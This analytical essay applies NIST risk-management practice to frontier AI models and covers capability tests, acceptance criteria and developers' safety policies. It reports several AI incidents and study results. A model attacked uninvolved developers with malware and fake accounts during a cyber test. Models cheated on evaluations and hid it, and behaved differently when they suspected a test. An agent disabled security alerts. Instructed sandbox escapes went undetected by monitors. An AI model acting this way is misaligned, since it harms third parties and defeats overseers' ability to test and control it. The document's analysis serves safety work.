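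The distinction between open and frontier models has also become harder to maintain. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but was behind both on a test of developing working exploits. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. During such a delay, the developer still controls the model's boundary and can watch how partners use the model, change it and test it again. Once the weights are published, these measures will not affect the copies.

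### Authorising each deployment separately

Defenders of the NIST RMF could reply that the framework can already accommodate most of this. Agencies choose their own boundaries and revisit them as part of monitoring. They have rules for systems that outside companies run, and a type authorisation can cover many identical copies of a system. Privacy controls deal with harm from authorised activity. On this view, developers only need to draw better boundaries.

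The boundary does not have to be a fixed line around a set of machines. OpenAI effectively redrew its boundary when it took frontier training offline. But an organisation can usefully include only what it can manage or control through a contract. If a model company included every customer's tools, it would be answerable for software it cannot inspect or repair, but excluding them would leave out much of the risk.

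NIST's advice on outside providers is also meant for the organisation that buys the service. NIST recognises that testing before deployment and continuous monitoring may not be feasible when the buyer has little influence over the provider or the service changes quickly. The buyer may then have to rely largely on trust. If trust is not enough, it can add its own safeguards, accept more risk, find another provider or do without the service. A hospital has these options when it is choosing a model, but not when someone else uses a model to attack it.

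A more promising remedy is to authorise each deployment separately from the model. The developer would decide whether to offer a model with a given set of safeguards, and each organisation using it would decide whether to deploy it to a particular group of users, with particular data and tools. NIST notes that senior executives outside government can apply authorisation at every level of a supply chain. It already expects an application to inherit some controls from its host system and add others.

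At the travel agency, a manager could let the model answer hotel questions, require an employee to confirm each refund, and bar the model from reading passport numbers. The developer could not have made those choices well, because it does not know how the agency handles refunds or who is available to check them. The manager also has a sensible boundary to work within, because the agency has one mission and one set of people.

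OpenAI did something comparable internally after the Hugging Face incident. It says it paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked whether each workload was safe. The same model could be acceptable for one workload and not for another. The pause and review took a lot of engineering work and delayed research, which suggests how much effort and delay the remedy would involve if every customer had to do it properly.

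Many customers would not be able to carry out a proper authorisation. The travel agency cannot examine the weights or repeat the developer's tests, so it would have to rely on the developer's report. NIST urges caution about such reliance because providers' assessments vary widely in their rigour and in the independence of the assessors. The five Pentagon officials who approved cloud services without reading all the documents had more help than a small business would have. A criminal customer would not carry out an honest authorisation, so deployment decisions can protect against carelessness but not against deliberate misuse.

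Separate decisions can also hide the total. Suppose 10,000 organisations each approve a deployment with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious incident in a year. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

Each manager has accepted a very small risk, and only the developer can see the larger combined risk. The incidents may not be independent, because a jailbreak that works on every deployment could make many of them fail in the same week. NIST's warning about widely shared components applies to whole sectors and nations as well as to single agencies. The developer therefore still has to decide about the model as a whole, based on all the deployments it expects. For open weights, it has to include deployments it will never hear about.

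Neither decision would have covered the incidents of July and September, because OpenAI was still testing or training the models involved. A developer that authorises only products would leave out the research environment, where its least understood models run with the fewest safeguards. That environment needs its own authorisation, with a list of permitted connections, a test of whether the model can make any others, and a condition that staff stop the work if it does.

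## What if the threats are not known in advance?

Anyone who authorises a research environment or a model's release needs an estimate of what could go wrong. Federal agencies make this estimate using NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), which splits a risk into parts that an assessor can judge separately. A threat source, such as a thief, starts a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes an adverse impact. Predisposing conditions are features of the surroundings that make harm more or less likely.

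The forgotten contractor accounts at the benefits agency show how the parts fit together. The percentages are invented.

| Part | Entry for the claims system |
|---|---|
| Threat source | A former contractor with a grudge |
| Threat event | The contractor logs in with an old account and reads medical files |
| Vulnerability | Some accounts stay open until the weekly check |
| Predisposing condition | Contractors can log in from home |
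| Likelihood of an attempt | 10% in a year |
| Likelihood that an attempt causes harm | 20% |
| Impact | Moderate: claimants lose their privacy |

The overall likelihood is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2% in a year. NIST does not prescribe a formula for combining the parts, and an agency may use ratings such as "low" and "high" instead of percentages.

The assessor judges how likely a hostile attack is from the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets, and how likely errors, equipment failures and storms are from how often they have happened before. The agency can do both reasonably well, because it knows how often its staff misdirect payments, and many other organisations have had trouble with former employees.

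Catalogues of past attacks help with hostile threats. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, maintains one called ATT&CK. It sorts attackers' methods, such as logging in with somebody else's working account, by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data. It also records which groups have used each method and how to detect it. MITRE's ATLAS database does the same for attacks on AI systems and includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks.

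A method enters these catalogues only after somebody has used or demonstrated it. This delay is tolerable when attackers mostly reuse old methods. NIST accepts that no assessment is complete, and it lists undiscovered flaws, incomplete knowledge of attackers, and limits on how closely the future will resemble the past among the sources of uncertainty. But an assessor cannot estimate the likelihood of a threat that nobody has thought of, and a new frontier model may create several such threats.

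### Abilities that testers discover

For most systems, attackers have to bring their own capability, but a developer that releases a frontier model may be supplying some of it and has to run tests to find out how much.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without planting a route for models to find. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

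Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution, including that the models ran without safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result therefore does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any well-defended company. Still, the test's builders misjudged how long it would last. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A three-year authorisation could easily remain in force after the risk assessment behind it is out of date.

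Even when testing shows a real jump in a model's abilities, the size of the jump can be hard to establish. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

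Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so more searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a code library that people had already checked heavily with other AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

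The timing of tests also matters. An earlier internal version of Mythos Preview performed about as well as GPT-5.5, so a developer that tested only that version would have underestimated the one it released. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which made it hard to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

Tests can also overstate an ability. AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated in some of them, for instance by looking up answers online (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited the test. Somebody therefore has to read what the model did before its score goes into a risk assessment.

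### Harms that have never happened

A developer worried about biological weapons has no count of past attacks by novices with AI help. Researchers can instead measure how much a model helps with the work such an attack would involve.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

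Four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to mean anything. People with AI did better on some measures, especially growing cells, and got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models may therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the chance.

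The experiment was less conclusive than its size suggests. So few people completed the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. Outside experts and forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would finish. Their error matters more widely because people usually rely on expert judgement when they have no historical data.

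Computer-based tests suggest a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory result is probably the better guide to whether a novice could carry out the procedures, because participants had to handle cells and equipment. But the laboratory study used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show that a model released in December 2026 is safe, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating its result as a worst-case estimate.

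Even a better experiment would not measure the whole likelihood. Suppose a group without AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a weapon in a given year. Multiplying that by Hong and colleagues' interval gives a chance with AI of between 0.7 and 2.6 in 100,000. If the starting chance is 1 in 1,000, the result is between 0.7 and 2.6 in 1,000. The top of the trial's interval is about 3.5 times the bottom, but the two starting chances differ by a factor of 100, and nobody has a record that shows which to use. Access to a helpful model could also change how many groups try.

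This may be one reason developers' capability thresholds describe what a model can do and mostly leave out how likely an attack is. Thresholds are harder to apply when abilities grow gradually. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold, but he wanted to know what number would have crossed it and doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. If a developer does not name the number beforehand, it can judge each small increase acceptable and never reach a point where it has to stop.

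### Misuses that appear after release

Attackers respond to safeguards by waiting, choosing another target, spending more or changing their method. NIST calls this threat shifting. If a classifier blocks a customer's request, the customer can split it into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts, or move to an open-weight model that has no classifier.

The public also searches for weaknesses far more than testers can. If a service has a million users and one in a thousand spends an hour on a given day trying to get round the safeguards, that adds up to 1,000 hours, roughly the effort that went into Fable 5's bug bounty. Most of these people will be less skilled than professional testers, but they can publish what works, and others can copy it. Developers should expect discoveries like the reported failure of Fable 5's safeguards after launch.

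Changes elsewhere can also make an old assessment wrong. NIST recognises "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise as technology, threats and an organisation's work change around a system. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. He argues that expecting AI to do only the things on some list is a bad premise. This is a good argument against treating any list of threats as complete, but a list is still useful for checking defences against the attacks it contains, which anyone with a model can still use.

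### When the model itself is the threat source

NIST sorts threat sources into hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment or software, and disasters outside the organisation's control. An incident at AISI in July 2026 does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

The UK AISI was testing how well seven models could hack simulated networks, with internet access switched on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that staff found 19 unsanctioned actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by Mythos 5, in ten of the 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%.

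In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook two uninvolved software developers for targets because names and keywords happened to match. It submitted code with hidden malware to their project, used a second fake account to vouch for the code, and sent emails pressing them to accept it. The developers refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The model used a hostile attacker's method, but no hostile person had asked it to. NIST's procedure calls for an estimate of intent if an assessor treats the incident as an attack, and for historical evidence, which a new model has little of, if the assessor treats it as a software failure. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to try to understand the behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently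 attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

An assessor therefore cannot determine a model's intent by asking it or reading its explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting the behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible for a risk assessment because the impact on the two developers would have been the same whatever the model's reasoning. AISI (2026) reached a similar conclusion about its own test environments, which have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

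### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a developer retrains its model after an incident like this, runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate may not be zero. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound, which the 3/*n* rule for decoy tests approximates, is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

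(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

A failure rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The real number could be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000. More tests help slowly:

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
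| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is far easier than showing that a serious failure is rare enough, which may take a developer millions of runs. A dozen expensive runs can be enough to establish a danger. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and the same calculation in reverse puts its success rate in that test above 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%, with 95% confidence.

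The bound holds only if the tests are independent. If the 1,000 tests are slight rewordings of 20 basic requests, they may provide little more evidence than 20 tests would, and the upper bound for 20 tests with no failures is about 14%.

The bound also holds only if real attempts resemble the tests. Suppose that 1% of a million real requests use a disguise that the testers never tried, and that it works half the time. That makes 5,000 failures, more than the bound allows. Another 10,000 tests of the original kind would not reveal the problem. Attackers choose requests that work, so a random sample of ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how often their requests will succeed.

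A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In an AISI test described by the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. This was a single test of a pre-release version, and considering the possibility does not mean the model acted on it. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

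Models can behave worse when they suspect a test, as Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found in one case. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

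One possible explanation is that the models misidentified what the test measured. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they inferred that they should, but only 22.8% of the time when they interpreted the test as being about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because the warning looked like one of those instructions. The study matched tests with real cases only approximately, so the exact gap is uncertain.

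OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so a developer can use such a test to choose the safer of two models. This pattern does not support the upper bound of 0.3%, however, because that bound depends on the failure rate itself, and the rates in tests and in use differed by at least ten percentage points.

### Planning for flaws nobody has found

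Security engineers have never had a complete list of threats either, so they have developed ways to work without one. With layered defence, an attacker who gets past one safeguard meets another. With assumed breach, engineers design a system as if an attacker were already inside it. NIST's guide to building cyber-resilient systems, SP 800-160 Volume 2, goes further and calls for systems that can anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks. If the benefits agency keeps payroll separate from claims, an intruder in one cannot easily reach the other, even if they got in by a method nobody had catalogued.

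SP 800-30 also allows an assessor to start from the impact and work backwards. A developer could begin with "a customer uses our model to shut down a hospital" and ask what would prevent or limit this, without knowing how the customer would do it. For a frontier model, the impacts are probably easier to list than the methods. NIST recommends combining two starting points because an assessor who uses only one can miss something.

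The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy results relies on the same ideas. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to repair flaws within hours, keep critical services running while they isolate and recover damaged systems, and take old systems offline if they cannot monitor them. He acknowledged that the advice was not new, only more urgent. It suits a hospital well because a tested backup is equally useful whether a person or a model planned the attack.

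Developers can use many of these practices on their own models, although several depend on the attacker being a person outside the system.

| Practice | Use with a frontier model | Where it assumes a human outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its task needs | Hardly at all |
| Isolation | Keep test machines away from other networks | The system inside is not searching for a way out |
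| Monitoring | Record actions and stop suspicious runs | The attacker does not know how the monitor works |
| Decoys | Watch whether a model attacks a forbidden target | An intruder who suspects a decoy goes away |
| Clean backups | Replace weights that an intruder has altered | The fault arrived after the developer made the backup |

Least privilege carries over best, because it limits the damage regardless of who or what misuses the access. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that switched off a monitoring system's security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it thought the instruction covered the alerts. No one had broken in or meant any harm. If the agent had lacked permission to change the alerts, its misreading could not have disabled them.

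Decoys work less well against a model than against a human burglar. A decoy can still drive away a burglar who recognises it, but a model that recognises one may avoid it and attack a real target the next day, and the developer will have recorded the avoidance as a success. Backups help against an intruder who tampers with the weights, but if the developer's own training produced the unwanted behaviour, restoring yesterday's copy restores the behaviour too.

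Monitoring remains useful, but it is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网 gives figures from one experiment, in which AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

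The 16% figure weakens the case for relying on a second layer when the first one fails, although it does not predict ordinary behaviour, because these were instructed attempts with the safeguards off. The layers may also fail together if the monitor is an AI model with the same blind spots as the model it monitors. A developer can reduce this risk by using a different model as the monitor and by adding limits that need no judgement, such as a cap on how long a task may run.

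Another difference is that human attackers have limited time and money, and can go to prison. Anthropic's aim of making jailbreaks slow and costly depends on these limits. Delay and cost give a criminal a reason to give up, but this deterrent doesn't apply to a model that is already running on the developer's computers at the developer's expense.

Resilience also depends on recovery being possible. The benefits agency can restore its records and pay claimants a few days late, but there is no comparable recovery after a dangerous pathogen has spread. For a harm like that, a developer has to rely mainly on prevention, with a safety margin wide enough to allow for what its tests missed.

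## How do developers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable?

The deputy director at the benefits agency accepted a slow recovery from backups because six extra hours would rarely delay a payment. A developer releasing a frontier model has to make the same kind of decision with larger possible losses and much weaker evidence. To decide consistently, it needs acceptance criteria that specify a level of harm, the highest likelihood of that harm it will tolerate over a given period, a safety margin for errors in its estimates, and a rule for adding separate risks together.

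Some industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. At that rate, one plane flying continuously would have such a failure about once in 114,000 years. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

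These figures appear in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review that lists what remains unsettled at each stage of risk management for frontier models and deliberately proposes no solutions. It finds that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of stating acceptance criteria of this kind.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

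A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended company. A risk threshold describes how likely a harm is, such as a 1% chance per year that the model causes an attack costing $500 million. The risk from a model can change even when its abilities do not. For example, it goes up if the number of ransomware gangs doubles, and goes down if most companies patch their software faster.

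Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often leave out such outside factors. A developer then finds it harder to explain why it chose a safeguard, because it has not tied the safeguard to a particular harm. Some harms, such as violations of people's rights, may not show up in tests of the model's performance.

Capability thresholds have the advantage that developers can test for them, whereas estimates of the annual probability of an attack that has never happened could be mostly guesswork. As a compromise, experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested quantifying the link between capabilities and expected harm where possible, and using systematic qualitative modelling where it is not. This seems sensible, as long as the developer says which method it used.

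### Turning a tolerance into measurements

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for linking the two kinds of threshold. The proposal starts with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity per unit of time. If the severity is hard to measure, the developer can attach a probability to a described scenario instead. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

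The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, usually a test of the model's abilities. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. The developer pairs their thresholds so that if the model reaches a given score on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a given level on the control indicator.

Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Level 3 is on a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND developed for protecting model weights from theft.

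A risk model has to connect the two halves of the pair. Suppose the harm occurs only if criminals steal the model's weights, use them to attempt a major attack, and succeed. The percentages below are invented.

| Situation | Theft in a year | Attempt after a theft | Success of an attempt | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on Cybench, security level 2 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| 60% on Cybench, security level 3 | 4% | 50% | 40% | 0.8% |
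| A stronger model, security level 3 | 4% | 50% | 80% | 1.6% |

Only the middle row meets the 1% tolerance. To keep the stronger model, the developer would have to reduce the chance of theft to:

0.01 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.025, or 2.5% a year.

Once a developer has set its risk tolerance and measured the model's capabilities, it can calculate how strong the safeguards must be. If it cannot make them that strong, Campos and colleagues say it should pause development. They note that few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so in practice a developer may have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

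The middle row passes only if its estimates are right. If the chance of theft is really 6%, the annual risk is 1.2%. A developer that wants to allow for estimates being off by a factor of two should aim for 0.5%, and the middle row also fails that standard. A safety margin can therefore block a release that would otherwise pass, so a developer under pressure to release will be tempted to trim it.

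The tolerance also works like a budget. If the 1% covers all cyberattacks involving the model, theft already accounts for 0.8%, which leaves 0.2% for customers who get past the classifiers. Campos and colleagues would let a developer divide its budget between capabilities according to their expected benefits, so a company that mainly sells coding tools might allow more cyber risk and less biological risk.

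The obvious weakness is the source of the percentages. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, backed by measurements where available. One question might be which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. But expert forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices were far too high, and Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risks in this way remains difficult.

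The calculation is still useful, because a reader who thinks 4% is too low for theft can dispute that figure and redo the calculation with a higher one. A developer that does not state its risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chose, but outsiders have no good way to tell what it is.

### What twelve frameworks contained

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A policy that does not mention a criterion gets 0%, partial coverage gets 25% or 50%, and an exemplary treatment gets 100%. Wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers produced the first scores and two others checked them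 for consistency.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

The second column includes the acceptance criteria. None of the twelve developers expressed its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. Some came close to specifying the severity. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Neither company stated how likely such harm would have to be before the risk became unacceptable.

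No developer set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis, which matters most for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The scores need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the policies promise, not what the companies do. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could gain marks for stating a risk tolerance that most people would find alarming. The criteria come from a framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both the framework and the study. Papadatos also co-wrote the *Open Problems* review, so the agreement among the three works is weaker evidence than it looks. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped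 G42 write the policy that came third.

The sample is also out of date. Anthropic earned the top score for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced. The gap that all twelve shared matters more than their exact ranking.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers' frameworks often leave out safety margins. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is because margins are hard to establish. Its early policy mentioned a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but in October 2024 the company disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not forecast the buffer with confidence.

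The other gap is aggregation. Developers usually judge each risk separately and do not explain how they decide about the model as a whole. A weighted sum is one established method, but it can hide a serious problem. Suppose a model's biological risk is at twice its limit and three other risks are each at half of theirs. With equal weights, the average is:

(2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875.

If a developer averages the risks, a model can pass while exceeding the limit that protects people from a pathogen. Another established principle allows a higher risk in one place if the organisation achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. This also leaves some people less protected when different people bear the two risks. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. A cautious developer could set a limit for each risk and another for the total,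 and require the model to meet them all.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed commitments

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to have certain safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, changed this by separating what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not.

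Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels on its own. RAND's report described its highest level of security as "currently not possible".

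These reasons reflect a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

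Anthropic has replaced its fixed commitments with a risk report that it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and it must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is closer to an authorising official's risk determination than the old approach was, because someone weighs all the evidence instead of checking whether the model has crossed a threshold. However, Anthropic does not set a limit in advance on how much risk it can accept.

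In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They say a report that finds the risk too high but still justifies deployment would attract less attention than a pause, which would have been a public signal that something was wrong. They are also concerned that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

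Williams and Freund's overall view nevertheless became more positive. A footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so the commitment to pause had always been conditional. Many people had believed it was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund prefer an openly limited promise to one the company would not keep, and they value the extra information in the risk reports.

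They are probably right that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. But a threshold fixed in advance, even an imprecise one, lets outsiders notice when a company changes its mind. A risk report can explain a decision much better, but a skilled writer can justify almost any level of risk if the policy never rules out a release.

Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it. A firmer rule covers one situation, in which waiting would hurt the company least. If Anthropic has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that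 catastrophic risk is contained.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the chapter may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks, broadly the large-scale risks of the most advanced models, are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must take measures before proceeding, such as withholding or restricting the model, adding safeguards and reassessing the risks.

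The company has to define its criteria beforehand and explain why they keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must include a safety margin that considers three sources of error:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have failed to bring out its full ability
- users may get round the safeguards, or the safeguards may fail

This covers two of the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found, but the Code does not specify how large the margin should be or how to add risks together.

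The company must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, describes how the company reached it, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The list is especially useful because it specifies in advance when the assessment stops being valid. For example, if a developer writes that its case depends on no universal jailbreak being public, it has to update the report when one appears.

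The Code does not set an acceptable level of risk. It requires measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and companies can choose to add estimates of the risk itself. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, one improvement is that companies have to decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of deployment. But two companies could still choose very different levels and each carefully justify its choice.

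### "It adds little to what is already available"

Developers sometimes argue that a release is acceptable because people can already get similar help from a competitor. This argument is about marginal risk, the difference one model makes compared with some baseline. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards. Moonshot used similar reasoning about open weights.

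The argument that a model adds little risk when similar or better models are already available is sometimes correct. The EU Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. European transport regulators apply a related principle, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

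It depends heavily on the baseline, however. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, with an earlier state of the world, with their own previous models and with competitors' models. A baseline that moves can allow the total to rise without anyone objecting. Suppose each release may add 10% to the risk posed by the release before it. After ten releases, the risk is:

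1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original level.

Every release met the rule. If the baseline had been fixed, the second release would have exceeded the 10% limit, because it would have been 21% above the baseline (1.1² = 1.21).

The comparison must also exclude any help that a competitor's safeguards would block. Two developers can each cite the other's risk to justify their own, so neither has to defend the level of risk they have reached together.

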